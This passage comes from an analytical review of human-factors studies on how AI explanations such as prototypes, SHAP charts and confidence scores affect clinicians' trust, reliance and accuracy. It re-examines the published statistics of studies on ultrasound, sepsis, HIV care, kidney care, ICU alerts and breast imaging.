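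Four of the ten did worse with explanations, though participant 6 did so by less than half a day. Participants 4 and 6 stayed within the model's range on every image in both stages, so their changes reflect only where they placed their estimates inside that range. Their results give a rough idea of how much someone's average error can vary when nothing important has changed. By that standard, participant 7's increase of 1.2 days may not mean much either. The increases of more than four days for participants 8 and 9 are harder to explain this way, as are the improvements of six or seven days for participants 0, 1 and 2.

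Participant 8 is the clearest case of someone put off by explanations. They had followed the model almost completely in the second stage, then lost interest and reported not revealing its predictions. Their agreement with the model fell to 69% and their error rose by 4.4 days. Someone who ignored every prediction would probably have agreed with the model about 35% of the time, the average when participants worked alone, so participant 8 may have looked at some predictions or remembered them from the previous stage.

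Participant 0, by contrast, reported more trust, and their agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%. Participant 1's performance improved by exactly as much as Participant 0's, though Participant 1 rarely agreed with the model in either stage. The explanations may have helped Participant 1 by indicating which part of the image to examine, or the improvement may have come from practice.

The comments don't reliably show how each participant's error changed. Participant 9 made one of the friendlier comments but had the largest increase in error. Participant 3 said the explanations had little influence, yet their error fell by almost three days.

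### Who came to distrust the model

Nicolson and colleagues didn't publish each person's trust ratings, but in their supplementary tables they compared the four participants who said they had found the explanations helpful with the six who had not. Each cell below gives the average rating with the prediction alone, then the average with the explanation.

| Statement | Six who found explanations unhelpful | Four who found them helpful |
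|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm | 3.50 → 2.83 | 3.00 → 3.25 |
| I distrust the algorithm | 2.17 → 3.33 | 3.00 → 2.75 |
| I felt the algorithm's estimates were accurate | 4.17 → 2.83 | 3.25 → 3.50 |
| I would be comfortable incorporating the algorithm into my clinical practice | 3.83 → 2.83 | 3.00 → 3.25 |

The small average decline in trust therefore combines a larger decline among six sonographers with a slight rise among four. The six also became less willing to use the algorithm in practice. Their answers about accuracy changed the most, even though the estimates were identical in both stages. The average and spread of their ratings show that all six first rated the accuracy statement 4 or 5, and that at most two still rated it 4 after seeing the explanations. At least four therefore judged the estimates less accurate than before.

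Exactly five of the ten sonographers gave a higher distrust rating after seeing explanations. We can work this out from the median change of +0.5 that Nicolson and colleagues report on the distrust statement. With ten people, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth changes when the changes are ranked from lowest to highest, so those two must add up to 1. Because the ratings are whole numbers, the fifth change must be zero or lower and the sixth must be at least 1.

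The five were probably all in the group of six, because only one pattern of individual changes fits the other published figures: the group averages, their spreads and the p-value of 0.084. In that pattern, the sixth member's distrust did not change. In the group of four, one person's distrust fell and three people's stayed the same.

Five in ten is a higher proportion than in the CORONET study, and this time it comes from ratings of the same predictions. It is still very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% for the share of similar clinicians who would react this way. Some of the changes may also be random, as with the CORONET ratings. If each of the six people who changed their rating had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time.

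The division into groups also needs some caution, because participants said whether the explanations were helpful in the same questionnaire as their final trust ratings. Someone who was annoyed by the end might have marked both down. *Painting the black box white* (2022), a study of electrocardiogram reading, found a similar link. Readers' ratings of explanation quality correlated strongly with their trust at the end (0.71) but only weakly with their trust at the start (0.27). Good explanations may have raised trust, or readers who had come to trust the system may have rated its explanations more generously.

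### Who made better estimates

Participants who agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them tended to improve more between the second and third stages (r = −0.74, p = 0.014). The correlation is negative because an improvement means a fall in error. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that participants knew whether the explanations were helping or hindering them.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers tested 47 factors for a link with the change in error, and three had a p-value below 0.05. Even if none of the 47 had a real link, we would expect two or three to pass that threshold by chance. Two of the three concerned the helpfulness of explanations and had identical correlations, so they hardly count as separate findings. None of the three would remain significant after a standard correction for 47 tests.

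Age, experience, frequency of scanning, familiarity with heatmaps and earlier opinions of AI did not significantly predict who would improve. The researchers conclude that no information available before the end of the third stage was a good predictor. But with ten participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderately strong predictor.

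They also seem to have overlooked one. Their list doesn't include the participant's error in the second stage, but we can calculate its correlation with the later change from the standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary between people. These were 6.6 days for the errors in the second stage and 4.2 days in the third, and the individual changes in the table have a standard deviation of 4.3 days. The three figures are related by a standard formula:

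4.2² = 6.6² + 4.3² + 2 × covariance

The covariance is about −22. Dividing it by 6.6 × 4.3 gives a correlation of −0.78, slightly stronger than the one for helpfulness. Participants with the largest errors in the second stage improved the most when they saw the explanations.

Part of this correlation is an artefact, because someone who happens to do badly in the second stage will probably do better in the third, whatever the screen shows. But part of it is probably real. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so those who had been ignoring it had the most to gain. Participants 0 and 1 had agreed with the model on fewer than half the images in the second stage, and each improved by 7.1 days. Participants 4, 6 and 8 had followed it almost entirely, and none improved by more than 1.1 days.

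It is therefore unclear whether the explanations themselves helped the people who improved. A second chance to consider the model's advice might have been enough.

### The third time through the same images

As in the melanoma study, explanations always came last, so practice may have made them look more useful than they were, or fatigue and boredom may have made them look less useful. Participants spent an average of 17.2 seconds per image in the second stage and 19.6 in the third, so there is no sign that they rushed. Seeing the model's less plausible estimates a second time may also have lowered trust, regardless of the explanations.

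One attitude did change significantly during the study. Sonographers' agreement that they were comfortable using machine learning to estimate gestational age in practice fell from 4.30 to 3.50 (p = 0.046). According to the article, this change occurred over the whole study, so we can't attribute it to the explanations alone.

In their supplementary tables, Nicolson and colleagues label the earlier ratings "Post-Stage 2", which would mean the whole fall happened between the prediction-only stage and the end. The label is probably a mistake, since the accompanying notes list participants' prior opinions of AI among the questions asked before the first stage.

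The fall in comfort also doesn't follow the pattern for trust. It was largest among the four people who had found the explanations helpful, whose average went from 4.50 to 3.00, compared with 4.17 to 3.83 among the other six. If dislike of the explanations had caused the fall, we would expect it to be larger among the other six. Comfort with machine learning in general clinical practice barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.9, so participants may have discovered how hard it is to judge gestational age from a picture.

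Nicolson and colleagues compared errors and reliance between stages with independent t-tests, which treat the two sets of results as coming from different people. A paired test is more suitable because it uses each person's own change. On the changes in the table, it gives a p-value of about 0.35 instead of 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect of explanations runs from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The average improvement is still not significant, but either a useful benefit or a small harm remains possible.

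This problem does not affect the trust ratings, which the researchers compared using a paired test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test). They used the same test for participants' confidence in their own estimates, which rose from 3.33 to 3.39 with explanations (p = 0.014). For confidence, though, they appear to have treated all 650 ratings as independent. They report a p-value far below 0.001 for the earlier rise in confidence, between the first two stages, and the test cannot produce a value that low from ten pairs. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so the p-value of 0.014 overstates the evidence that explanations raised confidence.

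### Did the explanations clash with how sonographers think?

Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match their own way of estimating age by eye. They present this as a hypothesis and support it with participants' comments. Participant 5, for instance, objected that the model had used a part of the skull where interference makes the image impossible to analyse by eye. In the thesis, Nicolson concludes more firmly that explanations can reduce trust when they don't match users' internal decision-making, although the study did not test this.

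That idea would have been difficult to test with this task. Sonographers are trained to measure a fetus but not to judge its age from appearance alone, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody is an expert at this. Participants had to improvise a method, so any clash was with that method rather than with established clinical reasoning. Sonographers doing a familiar task might spot a bad explanation more quickly or make better sense of a good one.

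Some of the confusion may have come from a design decision. Participant 3 couldn't understand why some explanations related to fetuses of completely different ages. In the standard version of this kind of model, each prototype counts towards only one category. Nicolson and colleagues removed that restriction because fetuses of different ages can share features, so a patch from a fetus of one age could support an estimate of another. But participants had been told that a resemblance showed the fetus was in the stated age range, so a matching patch from a much older fetus would seem to contradict the estimate it was supposed to explain. Clearer instructions might have prevented this without changing the model.

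The researchers may already have the data to test the hypothesis more directly than with comments written afterwards. In the first stage, before seeing any output from the model, participants marked the regions of each image that they had found most useful. If a mismatch lowered trust, the people whose marks overlapped least with the model's highlighted areas should have lost the most trust. The researchers don't report this comparison, and with ten people it could give only a rough answer.

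## Explanations that conflict with clinical judgement

Nicolson and colleagues suspected that their explanations had lowered some sonographers' trust because the explanations conflicted with how the sonographers judged images. If so, the problem is probably not limited to ultrasound. Any clinician who thinks a model's reasons are poor might also doubt its predictions, even correct ones. Most of the evidence for this comes from what clinicians said in interviews or while thinking aloud, and only one experiment comes close to testing it.

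### From an odd reason to a distrusted model

In the sore throat example, the clinician sees pus and swollen tonsils in the photograph and decides that the infection is probably bacterial. The software also gives a positive result, which mildly reassures her. Then she sees that the bar for redness is by far the tallest in the chart and the bar for pus is close to zero. Viral infections also make throats red, so redness seems to her a poor reason for a positive result, and pus, which she relied on, barely counted. She suspects that the software would give positive results for many viral infections. She now trusts it less, although she still agrees with it about this patient.

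Her inference is sensible, because a model's reasons are evidence of how it will treat other patients. How far her trust should fall depends on how often a sound model would give reasons that look odd to her. Suppose she initially thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound. Suppose also that a sound model gives an odd reason for one patient in ten, and an unsound model for one in two. By Bayes' rule, one odd reason would lower her 80% to 44%, and one plausible reason would raise it to 88%.

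These numbers are invented, but they suggest why clinicians who lose trust might be a minority. If 80% is a fair estimate, about 82 in every 100 in her position would see a plausible reason and gain 8 points, while the other 18 would see an odd one and lose 36, so the average would not change.

Explanations do not always lower trust in this way. A clinician who has not formed a view has nothing to compare with the chart, and one who has may blame the chart rather than the model, or decide that she has overlooked something herself. Often there is no conflict. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many interviewees felt that the SHAP charts agreed with their clinical experience. One saw NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at the top of the chart and said they would have guessed the same at first glance. If a conflict lowers trust, a match like that should raise it, whether or not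 the guess was a good one.

A clinician can disagree with the model in three ways. She may reject its conclusion, for example because she thinks the infection is viral. She may accept the conclusion but not the reasons, as above. Or she may see that the explanation contradicts a plain fact in the record, for example by citing pus when the patient has none. She can reject a conclusion without seeing an explanation, so that disagreement alone can't account for an explanation lowering her trust, though the explanation may settle the disagreement or make it worse. She can notice poor reasons and false facts only if she has an explanation to read.

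### Disagreement about what to do

Clinicians commonly disagree with software's treatment recommendations, because often nobody knows the right treatment. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied 24 intensive care clinicians as they made decisions about four patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software recommended doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers deliberately chose moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients.

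Each clinician treated one patient without AI and the next with a bare recommendation. For the third patient they also saw a SHAP chart, and for the fourth a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each. On seven-point scales, they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with the bare recommendation, and 1.08 points better for their confidence in their own decision. Yet they chose exactly the treatment the AI recommended about 42% of the time with any of the three displays, compared with 33% without seeing its recommendation.

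The gain in confidence may be partly due to practice, because the clinicians always saw the displays in the same order. No clinician rated the same recommendation both with and without an explanation, and none of the scales measured trust. The clinicians' comments as they worked are more useful evidence.

A senior physician, P12, saw a recommendation to start vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was not low, and remarked, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI". This is a clear loss of trust, but P12 was objecting to the treatment, which would have been just as visible without an explanation.

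Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which advise giving fluids first and adding vasopressors if blood pressure does not recover. Some evidence favours starting vasopressors earlier, so the AI may have been right to depart from the guidelines. Five clinicians, most of them experienced, judged the AI against their own practice. One of them, P20, did not think a recommendation was useful if it differed from what they would do, which rules out any recommendation that would change their decision.

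However, disagreement seldom led to outright rejection. Half of the 24 clinicians tended to accept part of a recommendation, such as the fluids but not the vasopressors, or to delay part of it. Seven others never let the AI change their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues also observed that clinicians tended to keep the same level of trust or scepticism across different kinds of patients. This is some evidence against the idea that trust rises and falls with each good or bad reason, although the clinicians saw four patients in under an hour and had little time to change their minds.

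An explanation can also settle a disagreement in the AI's favour. P18 wanted to restart vasopressors, then saw on the treatment chart that very few clinicians had done so for similar patients, and decided to give fluids instead.

Clinicians may want explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), Wu, Vera and colleagues showed a prototype to 16 staff at an HIV service in South Carolina, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers. It displayed each patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer controls the virus, and the factors behind that risk. One participant, P15, said they might open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high-risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but doubted they would if the AI agreed with them. P15 was predicting their own behaviour while using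 a mock-up with three hypothetical patients and preset risk levels.

If many clinicians read explanations mainly when they doubt a prediction, as P15 expects to, those who agree with a prediction will rarely discover that the model reached it for a poor reason. The melanoma and CORONET experiments showed every participant an explanation for every case, so they may have produced more disagreements with the model's reasons than ordinary practice would.

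### Reasons that don't fit the patient

Some clinicians in the sepsis study also found that the AI's explanations conflicted with their own reasoning. P24 saw a SHAP chart that prominently showed a low blood urea nitrogen level. The level often rises when a patient is dehydrated, so a low one is a strange reason to give fluids. P24 could not see why it would favour fluids over vasopressors and did not follow the AI's recommendation. P17 had assumed that the recommendation was based on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and was surprised to see blood urea nitrogen on the chart instead.

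P24's objection was understandable, but the SHAP chart explained only why the software had put this patient in a particular group, not why it had recommended fluids. The software sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results, then recommends the treatment that it estimates will give each group the best survival, based on past patients. A low blood urea nitrogen could help to place someone in a group without being a reason to give fluids. P24 therefore seems to have rejected the recommendation after reading a reason for the grouping as a reason for the treatment. P24 praised the treatment chart, which compared the likely results of different choices and so was closer to what a doctor would want to know.

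Unexpected reasons can also make clinicians think again about the patient. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics in China. AICare estimates the chance that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman expecting twins or more will give birth early. It shows how the risk has changed over past visits, lists the most influential factors and gives a short summary written by a large language model.

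The clinicians assessed five patients with AICare and five from ordinary records. Their average confidence in their assessments was 3.71 out of 5 with AICare and 3.29 without it (p = 0.018). But the study compared AICare with no AI at all, so the predictions alone might have produced the whole increase.

One kidney specialist interviewed, XY-03A, usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, but AICare emphasised sodium and parathyroid hormone. She said this "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research. BS-04B, a chief physician, distrusted AICare when it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where that contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that the model overemphasised uric acid.

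Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians learn from a disagreement when the AI's reason is plausible and dismiss it when the reason is not. The conclusion sounds right, but the argument for it is partly circular, because the main evidence that a reason was plausible is that the clinician accepted it. Asking other specialists to rate the reasons beforehand would fix this. The researchers also deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, but do not report whether the disputed reasons concerned those patients. If they did, the clinicians may have been reacting to bad predictions as well as bad reasons.

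In the full sample, senior clinicians trusted AICare slightly more than junior ones did (5.37 against 4.94 out of 7). They also examined individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often, according to screen recordings of 12 participants. This is the opposite of what we might expect if closer inspection lowers trust by exposing more bad reasons. It is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, because the recordings included just three junior clinicians.

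An explanation that only repeats the clinician's own reasoning is also not ideal, because it can do little more than reassure her. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, found that physicians valued AI information partly for fitting their current goals and adding to what they knew. XY-03A's response to sodium suggests that a moderately surprising reason may be more valuable to a clinician, if she can make sense of it.

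Signs may also be missing from an explanation because the model never had the information. When the HIV staff judged a patient's risk, they considered the viral load and the count of CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV attacks), as well as homelessness, money and family support. P9 said that laboratory data would probably not be enough for the AI to improve on their own predictions. In the sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians wanted to gather more information through bedside tests that the software had no access to, such as raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded.

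When an explanation chart has no bar for a factor a clinician considers important, the model may have lacked that information or given it little weight. A list of the main factors doesn't usually show which. If the model had no data on housing, it could still be reliable on everything else, and the clinician can allow for the gap herself. But if the data showed that a patient was homeless and the model treated this as irrelevant, it may have learned something false.

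### A disease recorded as zero

A clinician can notice that an explanation contradicts the patient's record without the medical judgement needed to decide whether cystatin C is a good reason. AICare's written summary flagged "digestive system disease" for one patient, although the recorded value for it was zero. XY-08B, a chief physician with more than 20 years' experience, commented, "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it."

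Contradictions like this should damage trust more than odd reasons do. A strange choice of blood test might reflect a pattern that doctors have missed, but there is no comparable excuse for getting the record wrong. In the earlier example, suppose that sound software misstates the record for one patient in 100 and unsound software does so for one in five. A single misstatement would then lower the clinician's confidence that the software is sound from 80% to 17%.

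Zhu and colleagues call such contradictions fatal to trust and describe catastrophic drops, but they could not have measured a drop because participants completed the trust questionnaire only once, after seeing all their patients. XY-08B also described using AICare to check whether her own reasoning was consistent with the data, and she saw a role for it on ward rounds. She may have stopped trusting that particular summary while still finding the rest of the system useful.

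The prediction itself may have been fine, since one model calculated the risk and a separate language model wrote the summary from a list of the first model's main findings. AICare scores each factor's importance from 0 to 1, without indicating whether the factor raises or lowers the risk. A risk model can reasonably give weight to the absence of a disease. If the language model received "digestive system disease" with a value of zero and a high importance, it could easily have described the disease as a danger. This is only one possibility, as the researchers do not trace the cause. XY-08B could see only the finished summary and had no easy way to tell which part of the system had failed.

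### Correct alerts with different explanations

Some clinicians appear to tolerate poor reasons for an alert. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. The interviewees saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient is likely to deteriorate. For each of two patients, they saw two lists of the three main factors behind the warning, each calculated by a different explanation method.

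All the warnings were correct, but the lists of factors differed. For the first patient, one list had the vital sign that triggered the alarm at the top, while the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the right sign but ranked it differently.

Two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction and both be correct. Suppose a patient has a high heart rate and a high breathing rate, and the model adds 60 points to her risk if either or both are high. SHAP averages over the orders in which the signs can be added. Whichever is added first accounts for all 60 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 30. Another method might remove one sign at a time and measure how far the risk falls. It would give both signs zero, because either is enough to keep the risk up. A clinician who saw only the second explanation might think the model had not used the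 patient's breathing rate.

The interviewees did not mind the differences much, as long as the warnings were accurate. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One nurse would take a warning seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what was wrong with the patient was the staff's job anyway. P1, a senior doctor, pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same conclusion.

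This seems to contradict the idea that bad reasons undermine trust in good predictions. Yet 12 of the 14 also said or implied that they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. P1, who wasn't bothered by the two methods disagreeing, said that information out of context would make them less certain. P14 preferred the second method because it fitted "my ground truth". For the first patient, only the second method missed the sign behind the alarm. If P14 was talking about that patient, the explanation that better fitted a clinician's expectations was the less accurate one.

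The interviewees' tolerance probably depended on knowing that the warnings they were discussing had turned out to be correct. An odd reason matters mostly as a clue to whether a prediction is right, so it matters much less once the outcome is known. A nurse who gets the same warning during a shift doesn't yet know the outcome and has only the reason to judge it by.

They also had to do very little in response to the software. An intensive care doctor who gets a warning goes to examine the patient, which limits the harm a wrong reason can do. P1 would trust such a system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. P12 and P24 were responding to software that did choose a drug or a dose.

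Rahman and colleagues did not measure trust on a scale, so they would have missed a modest fall. They also argue that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a tool, and less once it has a good record. If that is right, short experiments will tend to exaggerate the effect of bad explanations. Sessions in the sepsis study lasted 20 to 50 minutes, which is hardly long enough to learn from experience whether the AI's advice is good.

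### SHAP with a clinical interpretation

A direct test would give clinicians the same prediction with reasons that either fit or conflict with their judgement. The closest study so far is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025). It involved 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the software's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each clinician used all three versions, and the researchers varied the order.

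| Average | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Total score on trust questionnaire | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 2.97 | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| "There was too much inconsistency in this system" (1–5) | 2.49 | 2.02 | 1.84 |

(The first two rows combine the published averages for residents, fellows and faculty.)

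Acceptance of the advice and trust in it were both highest when a clinical interpretation accompanied the SHAP chart, but the chart alone also improved both compared with the bare result. The chart raised the trust score by 3.1 points, and the interpretation raised it by another 2.1. On average, then, a standard feature-based explanation did not reduce these clinicians' trust or acceptance.

The further gain may have come from clinical fit, meaning that the interpretation translated the bars into the kind of reasoning doctors use. But the version with the interpretation also included everything in the SHAP version, so clinicians may have preferred it because it used words, contained extra information, or looked as if someone had taken more trouble. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* gives some support to the idea that words mattered, since the medical students and members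 of the public in that study seemed to prefer text to charts. A version that put the SHAP bars into plain sentences, as long as the interpretation but without any clinical reasoning, would have helped to separate these effects.

A bigger obstacle to treating the study as a test of the mismatch mechanism is that none of the three versions was designed to contain reasons that clinicians would reject. The result suggests that a more clinical explanation can raise trust, but an explanation that contradicts clinical judgement might still have no effect on trust, or lower it a great deal.

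Among the 20 clinicians from surgical departments, the average trust score rose from 25.1 with the bare result to 30.9 with the interpretation. Their reliance, measured by weight of advice, did not change significantly (0.48 to 0.58, p = 0.67). In emergency departments, weight of advice nearly doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. The surgical staff may have liked the interpretation but not seen it as a reason to change their plans.

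Among the five clinicians who worked outside the medical, surgical and emergency departments, the average trust score fell from 29.0 with the result alone to 27.4 with SHAP, so at least one of the 63 clinicians lost trust when shown SHAP. The group's average rose to 32.4 with the interpretation.

The same five clinicians rated the system's usability from 0 to 100. With SHAP, their average fell from 69 to 65, but the standard deviation rose from 8 to 28. At least one person must therefore have scored the SHAP version below 50, although nobody had scored the result alone that low. Adding the clinical interpretation raised the average to 80.5 and reduced the standard deviation to 5. This would fit a clinician who found SHAP confusing or unconvincing until someone explained it in clinical terms, but the averages can't show whether any one person's scores changed this way.

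Some clinicians in the larger groups probably also trusted the result less with SHAP, although the averages there rose. Trust scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5 with the bare result and 3.7 with SHAP. If clinicians' scores in the two versions were correlated at between 0.5 and 0.8, which is a guess, then roughly 6 to 12 of the 63 would have scored lower with SHAP. Some of those falls would be random variation. The researchers published the full case data, so anyone could count the actual falls and check whether the same people's trust recovered when they read the clinical interpretation.

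## Explanations that add doubt or work

An explanation can lower a clinician's trust in a model even when the clinician finds nothing wrong with the model's reasons. It may show that the evidence was weaker or more mixed than the prediction alone suggested, or it may take too long to read. These two problems are easy to confuse because a clinician who has doubts will also read more slowly.

### A 70% risk, taken apart

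Suppose software tells a doctor that a patient with heart failure has a 70% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. On its own, the figure looks as settled as a blood test result. She then opens the explanation, a chart that starts at 30%, the average risk among patients in the software's records, and shows how the software reached 70% for this patient.

| Factor | Contribution (percentage points) |
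|---|---|
| Two emergency admissions in the past year | +35 |
| Gained 3 kg in the past week | +20 |
| Good kidney function | −10 |
| No NT-proBNP result on record | −5 |

The contributions add up to 40 points, so the chart is consistent with the prediction. But the doctor has several new reasons to hesitate.

She remembers that a nurse weighed the patient in a heavy coat. If the weight gain isn't real, the risk is probably nearer 50%, though she would have to rerun the model to get the exact figure. The software also took off five points because the patient had no NT-proBNP result. It has apparently learned that patients without one tend to do better, perhaps because doctors order the test when they are worried. If the laboratory lost this patient's sample, the reduction isn't justified. Both doubts are useful, and she could not have had either without the explanation.

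Some of the doubt that an explanation creates, however, comes from misreading the chart. The software has already subtracted the 10 points for kidney function, so a doctor who sees that bar and lowers her own estimate to 60% counts the kidneys twice. A chart with bars pointing both ways also looks less certain than one with every bar pointing up. But another patient could reach 70% with two upward bars of 20 points and no downward bars, and if the software's percentages are accurate, the two patients are equally likely to return.

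Confidence scores create doubt more directly, but they may lower trust mainly in software that would otherwise give only a label. Adding "70%" to the label "malignant" reveals that the model gives a 30% chance to other diagnoses, which the label alone doesn't show. A 70% risk that a patient will return already implies that three in ten such patients will not, so a confidence score would probably add less doubt.

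### Low scores on breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied AI decision support with 28 clinicians in breast cancer care, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified five sets of ten ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They had no AI help with the first set and saw the AI's label for each image in the second. The third set added the probability of each diagnosis, the fourth added the tumour's estimated location, and the fifth added which parts of that location were more or less certain. The AI was a working model with an accuracy of 81%.

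Clinicians rated their trust in each AI suggestion and their agreement with it on five-point scales. The researchers called a confidence score low if the model's highest probability was under 90%. They compared the ratings with those from the set that had only labels.

| | No score | Change with a low score | Change with a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.17) |
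| Agreement | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.12) |
| Decision time | — | about 50% longer (p = 0.009) | about 5% shorter (p = 0.82) |

With low scores, trust and agreement were lower and decisions took longer, as we would expect if the scores created doubt. The fall in trust was small, equivalent to one rating in six dropping by a point. The increase in trust with high scores was not significant, although the abstract states that they "substantially increased trust".

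*The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, almost certainly describes the same people, so the two papers count as one experiment. Both papers report tests of 28 clinicians with the same software and the same five sets. The average age is 42.6 in both, with the same standard deviation and the same mix of jobs. The average trust and agreement ratings for the bare labels match to three decimal places.

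The main difficulty with this experiment is that the scores were the model's own, not assigned by the researchers, so the low scores went to images that were hard for the model. Clinicians may have found those images hard too, or the model may have been wrong about more of them. Either could lower trust even if nobody looked at the score.

Suppose clinicians always rate their trust at 2.9 for hard images and 3.2 for easy ones, whatever the screen shows. If half the images are hard, the average rating without scores is 3.05. If the software then shows low scores for hard images and high scores for easy ones, trust will be 0.15 below that average with low scores and 0.15 above it with high scores. This pattern looks much like the real result, even though the scores in this example had no effect on trust.

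Other findings from the experiment are compatible with this. Trust correlated with agreement (0.85), so clinicians mostly trusted the AI on the images where they thought it was right, as in the melanoma study. When the probabilities first appeared, average trust hardly changed (−0.05, p = 0.54). Low and high scores may have had effects that cancelled out, but the researchers would have needed to show the same images with and without scores to test this.

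One result suggests that the probabilities made clinicians more sceptical. After each set of images, they rated the statement "I believe that the AI answers were accurate". The average rating was 3.04 for the bare labels and 0.32 lower in the first set with probabilities (p = 0.011). However, it returned to almost the bare-label average in the next set, which also showed probabilities. Each set used different images, so the AI may have made more mistakes in one set than another.

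The meaning of a low trust rating is also unclear. In the researchers' text, the question is how much the clinician trusts "the AI system", but in their screenshot it is about "the AI suggestion". A clinician who sees "malignant, 55%" should trust that suggestion less than one at 98%, but she might trust the system more because it shows her when to be careful. Bennette's work on image classification for the US Air Force builds on an earlier finding that people trust a poorly performing model more if its confidence scores are accurate. In the melanoma study, displaying low certainty did not change dermatologists' trust.

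### Did high scores lead to over-reliance?

Rezaeian and colleagues also report that clinicians were slightly less accurate when the AI gave a high score, and they suspect over-reliance. Their table shows accuracy falling by 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020) and by 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675). The two groups of images were of similar size, so it is odd that the much larger fall has the much higher p-value. The figures would make sense if two entries had been swapped and the 8.7-point fall were the significant one.

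How to interpret the 8.7-point fall in accuracy depends on whether it occurred on images with high scores or low ones. Images with low scores may just have been harder. A fall on images with high scores would be much more worrying, because clinicians would have done worst when the model was most certain. The average accuracy for each set in the 2024 paper fits slightly better with a fall on high-scoring images, but only the raw data could settle the question.

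Even then, over-reliance would be only one possible reason, and the researchers didn't report results separately for correct and incorrect suggestions. Agreement with the AI didn't rise significantly when the probability scores were high. Accuracy didn't fall when the scores first appeared, but it fell by about seven points in each of the next two sets, after the software began to show the tumour's location. If the scores alone had made clinicians over-reliant, accuracy should have fallen as soon as they saw them. The location display or harder images could explain the pattern just as well.

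### A familiar score and an unfamiliar AI

The strep throat study by Gomez and colleagues also seems to show that explanations create doubt. Providers used the Centor Score for four patients and then one of three versions of the AI for four others.

| | Centor Score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature bars | AI with similar photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
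| Understanding (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

Providers trusted the AI significantly less than the Centor Score when the AI came with accuracy figures or feature bars, but not when it came with similar photographs. No group saw the AI on its own, so this doesn't show that explanations lowered trust. For example, if providers would have rated the AI alone at 4.3, all three versions raised trust.

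Gomez and colleagues think familiarity probably explains the gap. Clinicians know the Centor Score well, and the American College of Physicians endorses it. Few had comparable experience with AI that reads throat photographs. A clinician could therefore prefer the Centor Score without having found anything wrong with the AI.

Providers agreed with the AI more even though they trusted it less, partly because of how the researchers counted agreement. The Centor Score displayed a likelihood of 11–17% for patients who had strep and 5–10% for those who did not. The researchers treated the higher range as advice to answer "positive", so a provider who saw an 11% chance of strep and reasonably answered "negative" was counted as disagreeing with the score.

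This had a large effect on the results. With the Centor Score, providers correctly identified only 10% of the patients who had strep, compared with about 60% when the AI's result was plainly labeled "positive". For patients without strep, providers agreed with the Centor Score 75% of the time and with the three versions of the AI 77%, 65% and 90% of the time. The higher overall agreement with the AI therefore came mostly from patients for whom the Centor Score's advice was easy to miss. Providers may have slightly distrusted the AI but still found its answers much clearer.

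Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.59), though they were roughly in the order one might expect from the doubt each version could create. Sensitivity and specificity figures openly show that the AI makes mistakes, and feature bars can show evidence against the prediction, whereas a matching photograph mostly supports it.

### Explanations that clinicians skip or misread

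The effort of reading an explanation could lower trust even when its content raises no doubts. A long or unfamiliar explanation takes time to read, so the clinician may skip it, skim and misunderstand it, or decide that the tool isn't worth the effort. Besides the CORONET researchers' report of extra effort, the best descriptions of this problem come from two studies by one team.

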